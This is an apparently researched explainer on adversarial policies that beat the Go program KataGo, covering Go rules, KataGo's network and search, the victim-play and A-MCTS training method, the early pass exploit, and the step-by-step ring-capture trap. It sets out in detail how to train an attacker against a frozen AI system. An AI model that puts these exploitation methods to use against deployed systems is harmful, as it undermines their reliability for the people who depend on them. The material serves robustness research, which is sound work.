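# Cyclic-group adversarial policies against KataGo and how they work

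## The rules of Go and how KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, an adversary, that beats KataGo in more than 97% of games at superhuman settings but loses to human amateurs. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. KataGo usually evaluates the ring as safe until a move or so before the capture.

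### Stones, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Black moves first. A stone stays where it is unless the opponent captures it. The player who holds more of the board at the end wins. The experiments use John Tromp and Bill Taylor's compact version of the rules, set out in *The game of Go* (2014).

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. An empty point next to any stone in the group is a liberty of the whole group. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group with exactly one liberty left is in atari, one move from capture.

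Suppose White has stones at D4 and E4, with nothing else nearby. They touch, so they are one group, and its liberties are C4, D3, D5, E3, E5 and F4. Black takes the first five of these while White plays elsewhere. Only F4 remains, so the group is in atari. White can still try to escape by playing F4, which makes a group of three stones with new liberties at F3, F5 and G4. If White ignores the threat, Black plays F4, which takes the last liberty and captures both white stones.

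A group's liberties are counted the same way whatever its shape. A group that forms a closed loop can have liberties both inside and outside the loop, and the opponent must fill all of them to capture it.

### Eyes, races and ko

A group becomes permanently safe by enclosing empty points, called eyes. One eye is generally not enough, because the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then play into the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. If the group has two separate eyes, the opponent cannot fill either one, because a stone played there would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye is open. A group that has two eyes, or can certainly make them, is alive. A group that cannot escape capture is dead, even while its stones remain on the board.

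Sometimes two neighbouring groups each lack two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. The players then race to capture, and in the simplest cases they can predict the winner by counting liberties. If both groups have four liberties, whoever moves first wins. If one has four and the other five, the group with five wins whoever starts. Strong players count liberties long before the fighting starts, because a player who notices too late that a group is one liberty short cannot save it.

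A ko is a position in which one player captures a single stone and the opponent could immediately capture the capturing stone, restoring the earlier position. Without a rule against it, the players could repeat these captures forever. The Tromp-Taylor rules forbid any move that repeats an earlier position of the whole board. The player who wants to recapture must therefore play somewhere else first, ideally making a threat the opponent has to answer, and retake the ko afterwards.

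### Scoring

A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets a point for every stone of their own on the board and for every empty point in an area bordered only by their stones. White also receives komi, a fixed bonus for moving second, which Wang and colleagues set at 6.5. If every point belongs to one player or the other, Black needs 184 of the 361 to win, since White's remaining 177 plus komi come to 183.5. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places handicap stones before White's first move.

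Under this scoring system, capturing a large group shifts the score by about two points per stone. If a group of 40 stones is captured, its owner loses 40 points and the captor usually gains the 40 emptied points, a swing of about 80, which is more than most leads.

Human players normally stop once they agree which stones are dead, and remove those before counting. Tromp and Taylor allow this as an optional shortcut, but Wang and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. Instead, a program counted the stones as they stood, except for enemy stones inside pass-alive areas, which were removed first. *KataGo's Supported Go Rules* (2021) defines a group as pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited consecutive moves. A game also ended as soon as every point belonged to a pass-alive group or to the territory of one.

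The researchers picked this variant because KataGo should be strongest under it. KataGo trained on games under many rule sets, none more common than this one, and its network receives the current rules as input. Unfamiliar rules are therefore unlikely to explain its losses.

### The network

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) described the original KataGo, which is built around a neural network that takes in a position and returns numerical estimates about it. The network is convolutional, meaning each layer computes new values for a point from the values in a small patch around it, three by three in most layers. Each three-by-three layer spreads information by one point. Wu's largest network had a five-by-five first layer and then 20 blocks of two layers each, so a signal could travel 42 points, more than twice the width of the board. Two or three of the blocks also compute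 averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point, which helps in situations such as ko, where a threat in one corner can decide a fight in another.

The attack's main target is a 2022 network with 40 blocks, which Wang and colleagues call Latest. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a network of that size has 46.6 million parameters.

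The input in Wu's version is 18 yes-or-no maps of the board and ten numbers for things like komi and the rules. The maps show the stones, the last five moves, the points where ko forbids a move, the stones with one, two or three liberties, and the stones that a ladder would capture. A ladder is a chase in which one atari follows another until the group runs out of room. A program could in principle work out most of this input from the stones alone. When Wu removed the game-specific inputs, along with two small endgame shortcuts, training took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength.

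The two outputs that matter most in play are the policy head, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, including passing, and the value head, which estimates the chance that the player to move will win. Further outputs predict who will own each point, the final score and the opponent's reply. The score prediction also affects play, because KataGo adds a bonus for the expected margin to the quantity it tries to maximise, so a big win counts for more than a narrow one. Wang and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe all the further outputs as training aids with no role in actual games.

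KataGo learns by self-play, starting from random moves and without any human games. On a recorded turn, a search (the next part explains how it works) divides its effort among the candidate moves. Training then adjusts the policy head to predict that division and the value head to predict who went on to win. For a single position the basic form of the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

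L = −1.5 Σ z(r) log ẑ(r) − Σ π(m) log π̂(m) + 0.00003 ‖θ‖²

Here z(r) is 1 for the actual result r and 0 for the other, and ẑ(r) is the value head's probability for that result. π(m) is the share of the search that went to move m, and π̂(m) is the policy head's probability for it. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. Search generally finds better moves than the raw policy does, so the network learns from a somewhat stronger player than itself, and each improvement in the network improves the next round of searches.

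Wu's main run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on up to 28 V100 graphics processors. Latest took about 57 million games and, by Wang and colleagues' estimate, at least 15,881 days of work for a single V100. KataGo played both sides in all these games. Wu added some variety with handicap games and odd openings, and by trying an alternative move in 2.5% of positions. But positions that neither side has reason to steer towards will probably still be rare in such data.

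### The search

The network's first impression of a position is already good. Monte Carlo tree search improves on it by looking ahead. The search tree begins as the current position alone and grows one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down through moves that the search has already tried, choosing at every turn the move c with the highest value of

V(c) + k × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

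until the walk arrives somewhere new. The program adds that position to the tree, runs the network on it, and works the result into the averages for all the positions along the path.

V(c) is the average estimate over all the positions the search has evaluated after move c, and it favours moves that have led to good results so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus. P(c) is the policy head's probability for the move, N(c) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves from the position, and k is a constant, 1.1 in Wu's paper. The bonus is large for moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(c) grows.

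A made-up example shows how strongly the policy affects the search. Let V run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. After 100 steps, move A has had 80 steps, an average V of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.5. Its total is 0.60 + 0.07 = 0.67. Move B has had 20 steps, with an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.50 + 0.16 = 0.66. Move C has a probability of 0.01 and has had no steps. KataGo gives untried moves a deliberately low provisional value, here about 0.40, and the bonus adds 0.11, for a total of 0.51. If A's average holds up, the search will leave C untried for several hundred more steps, however good a move it really is.

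On the opponent's turns inside the tree, the rule is reversed and selects the reply that looks worst for KataGo. It uses KataGo's own policy head, so the search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the way KataGo does. The adversary's search does not assume that its victim chooses moves the way the adversary does. When the steps run out, KataGo picks a move with probability proportional to N(c) raised to the power 1/τ. The temperature τ controls how random the choice is, and at low settings KataGo nearly always plays the move it has explored most.

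Each step of this procedure is called a visit, and the amount KataGo searches is usually measured in visits per move. With one visit, KataGo does no search. The network evaluates only the current position, and the program chooses a move using the policy head's output.

V and P come from the same network. Searching ahead corrects a mistaken estimate once the search reaches the end of the game or positions that the network evaluates correctly. Until then, the search averages one wrong estimate with others.

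### How strong Latest is

Strength in Go is usually measured in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. Wang and colleagues estimated Latest's rating through a chain of comparisons, starting with ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program that won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals at 80,000 visits per move. They took this to imply a win rate of at least 90% against the best human, whose goratings.org rating was then 3,845, so they placed ELF 400 points higher, at 4,245. A later ELF network was about 150 points stronger, and the best network in Wu's paper was about equal to that one, so its estimated rating is 4,395.

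Latest without search won 27 of 3,200 games against Wu's network at 1,600 visits, a deficit of about 823 rating points. Going from 1,600 to 80,000 visits raises the rating of Wu's network by roughly another 834 points, by extrapolation. Subtracting both from 4,395 gives Latest without search a rating of 2,738, that of a weak professional. Results on the public server KGS, where slightly older KataGo networks play without search, suggest a similar strength, that of a top-100 European player. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, uses the same label.

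Search quickly increases playing strength, by a nearly constant amount for each doubling of visits. The table's figure for 4,096 visits follows from later work by Tseng and colleagues, who rate their own network at 5,017 with that much search, 107 points below Latest.

| Visits per move | Estimated Elo of Latest | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | within the world's top 500 |
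| 128 | no figure given | roughly where superhuman play begins |
| 512 | 4,500 | over 600 points above the best player |
| 4,096 | 5,124 | almost 1,300 points above the best player |

The anchor is the weakest part of these estimates. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, twenty wins out of twenty show with 95% confidence only that the win rate is at least about 83%. Starting from 83% would lower every figure by about 120 points, which could move the 128-visit threshold slightly but would still leave Latest at 512 visits far above human level.

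Tseng and colleagues use a lower threshold for superhuman play, 64 visits, but they estimated it for stronger KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. With 64 visits, those networks have estimated ratings of 3,951 and 3,967, while the highest human rating the site had ever recorded was 3,877.

All these numbers depend on ratings being transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C by a predictable margin. This seems to hold well enough among players who are all trying to play good Go. But the adversary beats Latest and loses to amateurs whom Latest would easily beat, so no single rating could describe its strength.

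## How the adversary is trained

The adversary learns much as KataGo does, by playing many games and training a network on them, except that its opponent never learns. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues) described the method in November 2022, and the 2023 version keeps nearly all of it. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, under a scoring rule that human players normally set aside. The ring attack appeared only after the researchers had blocked that strategy and run the training again.

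### What the attacker may do

In this threat model, or set of assumptions about an attacker's powers, the attacker is one of the two players and can only place stones and pass. Most earlier attacks on such networks tampered with the network's input, which a real opponent often cannot do.

The attacker has gray-box access to the victim, meaning they can give its network any position and read the outputs, but cannot see its weights, the millions of learned numbers inside it. Tseng and colleagues add that the attacker also cannot compute gradients through the network, which would show how to change an input to push the output in a chosen direction. The victim is fixed, so it does not learn from its losses. Anyone who can run their own copy of a finished Go program has this kind of access. KataGo's weights are public, so the researchers chose not to use information that was available to them.

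Fixing the victim makes the problem much easier, for a reason that Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, spell out. If one player's policy π never changes, that player's replies are simply part of the environment, and the other player faces an ordinary single-player learning problem. The ideal solution is the best response,

b(π) = argmax over σ of v(σ, π)

where v(σ, π) is the probability that policy σ beats π. Nobody can compute b(π) for a game as large as Go. But any trained adversary gives a lower bound, because if it wins 90% of its games, the best response must win at least 90%.

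Wang and colleagues measured the adversary's training time as well as its win rate, because a high win rate alone doesn't show how hard the winning strategy was to find. Timbers and colleagues illustrate the difference with two chess programs, a strong one that loses to one particularly clever line and one that always resigns. Both are as exploitable as a program can be, but a winning line is harder to find against the first. Measuring training time also rules out the trivial attack of training KataGo for longer until it beats its older self. Wang and colleagues were looking for a cycle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats some third player, and the third player beats the adversary. A new method that produced a better all-round Go player would not really have counted as an attack, even if it needed little compute.

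The search for an adversary that could exploit KataGo might have failed. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. KataGo, which was trained by self-play, might have come close enough to one that no opponent could get more than a slight edge.

### Victim-play

Wang and colleagues call their training procedure victim-play. It repeats four steps:

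1. The adversary plays complete games against the frozen victim. On its own turns it runs a search of 600 visits. On the victim's turns the victim moves as it would against anybody.
2. The program saves data from the adversary's turns only: the position, how the search divided its effort among the moves, and who eventually won.
3. The network trains on this data just as KataGo's does, using each saved position at most four times.
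4. The updated network plays the next batch of games.

Step 2 is the main difference from self-play. If the network also trained on the victim's turns, it would partly learn to copy the victim rather than exploit it.

The researchers also turned off several features that make KataGo useful as a teacher but don't help an attack, such as handicap games and random komi. They kept KataGo's mix of board sizes, from 7 by 7 upwards, so only 35% of the training games were on the full 19-by-19 board.

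### Searching with the victim's own policy

KataGo's search uses one policy for both players, which is right in self-play. This would work badly for the adversary, because a search that simulates good replies will discard any trap that a good player would see. Adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS) instead uses the victim's network to simulate the victim's moves.

On the adversary's turns, A-MCTS chooses moves with the same formula as KataGo's search. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's network on the position and samples a move from the policy head's probabilities. If the policy head gives a blunder a probability of 95%, about 95 of every 100 simulations that pass through that position will follow the blunder.

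The search also counts positions differently. Each position x in the tree has a weight:

- w(x) = 1 if the adversary is to move,
- w(x) = 1 if the game is over,
- w(x) = 0 if the victim is to move and the game goes on.

In the formula, N(c) becomes the total weight of the positions after move c, and V(c) becomes the weighted average of their values. The adversary's estimates for positions where the victim is to move therefore have no effect. The likely reason is that victim-play saves no data from those positions, so the adversary's network never learns to evaluate them.

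For example, suppose four walks go through a move c, with values again running from −1 to 1. The first walk adds the position right after c, which has weight 0 because the victim is to move. On the second, the victim's policy produces a sensible capture, and the adversary's value head gives the resulting position a value of −0.6. On the third, the victim's policy produces a pass, and the value is 0.2. On the fourth, it produces a pass again, the adversary also passes, and the game ends in a win worth 1. So N(c) is 3, and V(c) is (−0.6 + 0.2 + 1)/3 = 0.2. An ordinary search would have sent most later walks to the capture, because it is the worst reply for the adversary, and V(c) would have fallen towards −0.6.

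Wang and colleagues describe four variants, which differ in how they predict the victim's moves.

| Variant | How it predicts the victim's move | Cost or access |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | samples from the victim's policy head | the cheapest |
| A-MCTS-S++ | does the same after averaging the policy over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does by default | extra runs of the victim's network |
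| A-MCTS-R | runs a new search for the victim at every position where the victim is to move | multiplies the cost by the victim's visits |
| A-MCTS-VM | samples from a copy of the victim's network, trained further to predict the victim's moves against this adversary | as cheap as S during play, but needs the victim's weights |

A-MCTS-S models a victim that does not search perfectly, but it underestimates one that does. A-MCTS-R corrects this by simulating the victim's search, which can use the same settings as the real one. Its predictions can still be wrong because the search is partly random. Against a victim with 128 visits, A-MCTS-R needs 128 times as much compute for both training and play. Wang and colleagues included it mainly to measure how much A-MCTS-S is weakened by assuming that the victim does not search, and they sometimes gave the simulated victim fewer visits than the real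 one to save time.

### A random start and weak opponents first

The adversary's network starts with random weights because the threat model rules out copying the victim's weights. Wang and colleagues also thought a random start would encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses rather than just become a stronger Go player. The network has 6 blocks and 96 channels (values stored for each point on the board), compared with 40 blocks and 256 channels for Latest. Evaluating one position takes about 0.7 billion arithmetic operations, compared with 33 billion for Latest. The saving is smaller in practice because A-MCTS also has to run the victim's network.

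An untrained adversary that loses every game learns very little from the results. In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary that learned to beat a program trained for 50,000 steps, but not the same program trained for 100,000 steps or more. They think it failed because it never won a game it could learn from.

Wang and colleagues had two remedies. They kept KataGo's additional training targets, such as who ends up owning each point, so that the adversary's network learns something about Go even when it loses. They also used a curriculum of increasingly strong victims, starting with early checkpoints (copies of KataGo's network saved during its training). When the adversary won often enough against one victim, it moved on to the next. The run that produced the cyclic-adversary had 28 curriculum steps.

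| Steps | Victim | Visits per move | Win rate needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | checkpoints 39, 49 and 63 (6 blocks) | 1 (no search) | 50% |
| 4–6 | checkpoints 79, 99 and 127 (10, 15 and 20 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 7–10 | checkpoints 200, 300, 400 and 469 (40 blocks) | 1 | 50% |
| 11 | Latest | 1 | 50% |
| 12–21 | Latest | 2, doubling at each step to 1,024 | 75% |
| 22–24 | Latest | 1,600, then 4,096, then 8,192 | 75% |
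| 25–28 | Latest | rising to 131,072 | 75%, until the last step |

Checkpoint 39 had trained on about 6.6 million positions, roughly 0.2% of what Latest had seen.

This curriculum requires more access than the threat model allows, because an attacker who can only query one finished program cannot train against its earlier, weaker versions. KataGo's whole training history is public, but a company selling a Go program probably would not publish its own. An attacker without those versions could still start with the victim's search turned off and increase it gradually, but would have to find their first wins against the full-strength network, which is the stage where the chess attack got stuck.

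### The first adversary wins by passing

The 2022 run used a shorter curriculum of six checkpoints, from checkpoint 127 to Latest, all playing without search. It took about 92,000 games and the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 GPU. The strongest network from this run, the pass-adversary, won 1,047 of 1,048 games against Latest without search.

The pass-adversary takes a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo surround the rest of the board, and scatters stones there that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo then passes with those stones still on the board, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. An empty area that borders both colours counts for neither player, so the scattered stones deprive KataGo of much of its territory. The adversary's corner contains no KataGo stones, so it counts in full.

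Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. Latest passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its final move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% and predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86. The adversary predicted the score with a root mean squared error of under 2 points, compared with more than 220 for KataGo. A much smaller network can evidently learn to score these positions, which fits the researchers' guess that KataGo had seen too few like them in self-play.

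The weakness was broad enough for crude programs to exploit. A program that plays random moves as close to the edge as possible won 45% of its games against Latest without search when Latest played Black, mostly because of komi. Checkpoint 127 without search lost every game to that program and to another that plays random legal moves. This probably explains how an adversary with random weights could start training against a network as strong as checkpoint 127.

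A little search mostly protects KataGo from the pass-adversary, but published figures differ on how much it needs. The 2022 paper reports that the adversary, using 4,096 visits, won 54% of games against Latest with 64 visits. In a NeurIPS workshop abstract that year, Wang and colleagues reported a win rate above 80% against a "near-superhuman" KataGo. In the final paper, the pass-adversary won only 15.3% of games against Latest with 8 visits, and giving the adversary more search did not help. With A-MCTS-R, it won 87.8% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. The final figures are safer to use, and they show that the pass-adversary beat KataGo at professional strength but not at superhuman strength.

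### Was it only a technicality?

Many Go players would say that KataGo had won these games, because two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, removed them and counted a huge win for KataGo. Some critics suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned, or the researchers had configured it, to play as people do. This is reasonable on its face, since KataGo has an optional setting, friendlyPassOk, that encourages passing when the game seems nearly over, and it can propose which stones are dead when it plays on Go servers.

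Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned all such options off. Most of their games used KataGo's command for matches between programs, which does not support those options. KataGo had also trained on these rules. Its developer, David Wu, told them that this exact variant made up "a few %" of the training data, which is more than a million of the 57 million games. He put the share at perhaps 10% to 20% if it included variants that differ only in ways irrelevant here.

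The reply refutes the idea that KataGo was playing by other rules. Its value head predicted a nearly certain win in positions that were about to become heavy losses under the rules in its input, which is an error whatever one thinks of those rules. But the critics have a point about the kind of error, because KataGo had outplayed the adversary everywhere except in the final cleanup, and the trick would not help someone playing KataGo under human rules.

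Timbers and colleagues, a group mostly at DeepMind, had found a similar exploit two years earlier. They attacked their own replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. Their method, approximate best response, is close to victim-play with A-MCTS-S. It freezes the opponent, trains an AlphaZero-style attacker against it, and samples from the opponent's policy during the search. The attacker learned to beat the replica at Go however much search the replica used, although more search made the exploit slower to find. It too won on the final count, after playing until the board was nearly full and both players passed. The replica predicted a win until the end. In one such game, the replica's search lowered its estimate for passing from a certain win to 0.23, but passing had already collected so many visits that the replica chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues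 acknowledge that human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the game.

Wang and colleagues added the curriculum of checkpoints and the option of simulating the victim's search, but they do not claim a conceptual advance over this work. The larger difference is that KataGo's strength is better established than the replica's. The replica in the 2020 paper beat two older Go programs, Pachi and GNU Go, in every game, which shows only that it was at least a strong amateur. Wang and colleagues report that in a 2022 version of the work, the attacker won 90% of games against a replica without search and 65% when the replica had 800 visits. They estimate that with 800 visits the replica was between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman. The range is wide because the program is private and has never played KataGo or a human, so they had to compare it indirectly, through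 GNU Go, Pachi and older versions of AlphaGo.

### Forbidding the pass

The researchers patched the victim to test whether passing caused the losses, and to force the adversary to find what the website *Adversarial policies in Go* calls "a more interesting attack". Their pass-alive defence is a few hand-written rules in KataGo's code. After the search, the program sets the probability of passing to zero as long as a legal move remains outside the victim's own pass-alive territory, which is territory it could not lose even if it never moved again. The patch also forbids the victim to play inside that territory, because a KataGo that could not pass might otherwise fill in its own liberties until it lost the area.

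The patched Latest won all 1,600 of its games against the pass-adversary. So the early pass caused the losses, and the adversary had no other way to win.

The defence has drawbacks. The patched KataGo plays on long after a game is decided, which is tiresome for a human opponent, and it depends on hand-written knowledge of Go that the network did not learn. It also has a new weakness in seki, a standoff in which two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. Both players should leave a seki alone, and pass if nothing else remains on the board. Wang and colleagues show a position with a seki in one corner where Latest, playing Black with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version has to play into the seki, so White captures the stones and wins by 25.5 points.

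One adversary started training from the weights of checkpoint 63 instead of random weights. It beat the patched Latest by repeatedly setting up sekis, but lost to the unpatched version. An adversary trained against a patched victim may therefore have found only a flaw in the patch. Playing it against the unpatched program shows whether its attack also works without the patch.

The cyclic-adversary passes that check. It was trained with the same attack, using a random start and the 28-step curriculum, against victims that all had the pass-alive defence. It beats Latest about as often without that defence as with it. Its wins don't depend on how the players treat dead stones at the end of the game, because it captures a large group and removes it from the board.

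### What the attack cost

The cyclic-adversary was more than a hundred times as expensive as the pass-adversary, but still much cheaper than its victim.

| | Pass-adversary | Cyclic-adversary | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million | 56.6 million |
| V100 GPU-days, 2023 estimate | 20.4 | 2,223 | at least 15,881 |
| Share of Latest's compute | 0.13% | 14.0% | – |

Training the cyclic-adversary took less than 2% as many games as training Latest but 14% as much compute, because most of that compute went to choosing the victim's moves. Near the end of the curriculum, Latest was searching up to 131,072 positions per move in training games. After 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6% of Latest's compute, the adversary was winning 94% of games against the patched Latest at 4,096 visits. The remaining thousand or so GPU-days raised that only to 95.7%.

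The estimate of the adversary's training compute is fairly reliable. Wang and colleagues knew how long they had used each of four types of processor, and they converted the times into V100 days by measuring how quickly each type generated games. The figure for Latest is rougher. They started from the 6,730 GPU-days recorded for an earlier stage of KataGo's training and scaled this up by the amount of training data. Later training used more search per move and networks at least as large, so each new position probably took more compute than they assumed, and they therefore call the result a lower bound.

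Tseng and colleagues later estimated that Latest took 21,681 GPU-days to train and left the adversary's figure at 2,223, which lowers the adversary's training compute to about 10% of Latest's. The first network in the adversary's training run that could beat Latest without search had taken only 164 GPU-days, less than 1% of their figure for Latest, and was not yet using the cyclic attack.

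## How the trap unfolds on the board

The finished cyclic-adversary plays nearly every game to the same five-stage plan.

### The stages of the attack

1. The adversary places a few stones, which become the inside group, in an area where KataGo is or will be strong. By normal standards this group is dead.
2. KataGo surrounds the group. When the surrounding stones join up on the far side, they form a ring.
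3. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside, slowly and with gaps between its stones.
4. It fills the ring's liberties while KataGo mostly plays elsewhere.
5. It fills the last liberty and removes the whole ring from the board.

KataGo can play the second stage without making a mistake. Surrounding an invading group is normal play, and in one game that a human won with this method, Wang and colleagues judged that closing the ring was the best move. KataGo's mistakes come later, when the ring needs protection and it plays elsewhere.

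*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer that includes a recipe for human players, recommends making the inside group small, with barely enough space to live, whereas the adversary's inside groups usually look dead. Either kind works if it is still on the board when the ring is captured. Until KataGo plays the moves needed to capture it, a dead group occupies points that the ring could have used as liberties and eyes. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on a Go server's forum, one player noted that the spaces inside KataGo's group were full of dead stones that KataGo could not capture immediately.

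The outer stones can be weak too. According to the recipe, they don't need eyes of their own, as long as they stop the ring from breaking out to the rest of the board.

Because the net is so loose, KataGo has many ways to save the ring. It can capture the inside group, which usually leaves a space large enough for two eyes. It can connect the ring to another living group, or capture some of the surrounding stones, which opens a gap and adds liberties. Sometimes it can make two eyes without capturing anything. Wang and colleagues note that in one game, which a human won after giving a KataGo bot nine handicap stones, the bot could easily have made its group live or captured key stones even after the group was fully surrounded. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere because its network rates the ring as safe, so protecting it appears to gain nothing.

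### A liberty race with numbers

If KataGo doesn't break out, the result depends on which group runs out of liberties first. In this made-up example, KataGo is Black, and its ring has eight liberties, all on the outside. White's inside group has five, none shared with the ring. White's outer stones are safe, and neither group can gain liberties. White moves first and fills one of the ring's liberties every turn, while Black plays elsewhere. The table shows the position before each of Black's moves.

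| White has filled | Ring's liberties | Inside group's liberties | If Black starts racing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | Black wins, with two moves to spare |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | Black wins, with one move to spare |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | Black wins, with none to spare |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | White wins |

When the ring and the inside group have five liberties each, Black can still save the ring by filling a liberty of the inside group. If both players keep filling liberties, Black's fifth move captures the inside group while the ring has one liberty left. If Black plays elsewhere, White reduces the ring to four liberties. Black then needs five more moves to capture and White needs only four, so White captures first.

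Wang and colleagues measure such traps by their moves-to-capture, the number of moves from the victim's last chance to save the game to the capture of its group. Here the count is nine, because after Black's mistake White makes five moves and Black makes four. If each group had one more liberty at the critical moment, the count would be eleven. An adversary can therefore put more moves between the mistake and the capture by setting up positions in which both groups have more liberties.

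Suppose the position in the last row of the table also had two white stones in atari next to the ring. Black could capture them, raising the ring's liberties from four to six. White would then move first but need six moves to Black's five, so the capture would win the race for Black. Connecting the ring to a living group would end the race immediately.

Shared liberties make counting harder. Nakamura (2009), in *Counting liberties in Go capturing races*, gives a formula by Müller for simple races in which each liberty takes one move to fill. Applied to a ring without an eye and an inside group that has one, with KataGo to move, it comes to this: KataGo can win the race if

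r − i ≥ s

where r is the number of the ring's outside liberties, i is the number of liberties in the inside group's eye, and s is the number the two groups share. KataGo has to fill the shared liberties before it can play into the eye, and each one it fills is also a liberty of its own ring. Shared liberties therefore help only the group with the eye.

In an example from Nordic Go Dojo's *Semeai 101*, one group seems to have seven liberties and the other only four. The groups share three liberties, and the one with four has an eye. If the group with seven were a ring, r would be 4, i would be 1 and s would be 3, so it would win only if its owner moved first. A player who simply counted seven against four would expect to have moves to spare, and would lose the race by playing elsewhere.

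### Holding enough of the rest of the board

The capture wins the game only if the adversary has kept enough points elsewhere. Suppose the adversary is White and captures a ring of 40 stones around an area of 16 points. All 56 points then belong to White. With komi, White needs 178 points to win, so it must also hold 122 of the other 305, or 40%.

People who copied the attack have lost games even after capturing KataGo's stones. A player in the OGS discussion who killed a large group and still lost concluded that the rest of the game needed more attention. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, describes a similar game in which a human captured a strong KataGo bot's ring, but the bot had enough points left to win.

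The adversary's own games are rarely close. The website's *Cyclic attack* page lists ten games against the patched Latest (the version that cannot pass early) with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. Wang and colleagues think the margins are large because the adversary either captures a big group or gives up almost everything trying. In one loss to Latest with ten million visits, it finished 282.5 points behind, which means it held about 36 of the board's 361 points.

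### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong amateur (6 dan), annotated a typical win by the adversary. The victim, playing Black, was the patched Latest with 1,600 visits. According to *Game analysis*, the website's version of the commentary, the adversary was an earlier network from 498 million steps into training.

White's moves are poor from the start. Before move 10, the victim estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine says a human in the victim's position in a high-level match would also have a large advantage.

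On move 20, White starts to build what will be the inside group, in one quarter of the board. The group is a "square four", meaning that its eye space is four points in a square. This shape is dead even if its owner moves first. Pandanet, a Go server, explains in a beginners' lesson that the owner can divide the space only by filling one of the four points, and the opponent then takes the middle one of the remaining three, which leaves a single eye. But to remove the stones from the board, the opponent still has to fill the space from inside. Nakamura notes that in a race an eye space counts for at least as many liberties as it has empty points, so this dead group has at least four, plus any liberties outside its eye.

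Elsewhere, White plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect this helps the attack later. Black is already strong in the centre by the time White plays there, so it often doesn't answer White's moves.

White begins the encirclement on move 74, with the help of its "dead" stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it gradually surrounds Black's stones in the top left, while Black joins them into a ring with no connection to its other groups. Black could still have saved the ring on move 189, its 58th turn after the encirclement began. The commentary marks a point where Black could have played, and Pelrine thinks even someone with only a few months of Go experience might have found a rescue. Black would then have won by a huge margin. It plays elsewhere, and after that no move can save the ring.

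(The commentary at one point attributes move 189 to the adversary. This must be a slip, because Black plays the odd-numbered moves, and the caption to the position describes what the victim could have played "instead".)

The game goes on for another 109 moves, and White wins by 83.5 points. The score before komi is 219 for White and 142 for Black, so Black would have won if it had kept 42 of the points that went to White. The adversary need not hurry once the ring is doomed. In a game by one of the later variants, described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the last chance to save the ring came on move 232, and the capture came on move 341.

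### How training arrived at the ring

To trace how the strategy developed, Wang and colleagues sampled games about every 10% of the way through the adversary's 545 million training steps. At each point they took five games against each of four victims: checkpoint 39, checkpoint 127 and Latest, all without search, and Latest with 4,096 visits. All four had the patch against early passing. One expert player studied the roughly 200 games for patterns. In every game the adversary won, a capture that the victim had misjudged decided the result.

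Early in training, the adversary does well against checkpoint 39 but improves only slowly against the others. The expert found no consistent plan in these games. The victim could usually have saved its stones until shortly before the capture, which suggests that KataGo's early networks often misjudge liberties when they play without search.

By about 220 million steps, the adversary consistently beats checkpoint 127 and Latest without search, using a recognisable method. It gets the victim to build a very large group with few liberties, then surrounds it with kos and single stones in atari. The victim could gain liberties by capturing these stones, but each capture takes a move. Often, the group has two liberties left when the victim fills one of them to connect two parts of its position. The adversary then fills the other and captures everything. In one example, Latest could have given up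 some stones at the bottom of the board to save its main group. It connected them instead, and soon lost its entire right side. At this stage of training, the captured group is sometimes a ring, but more often it is not.

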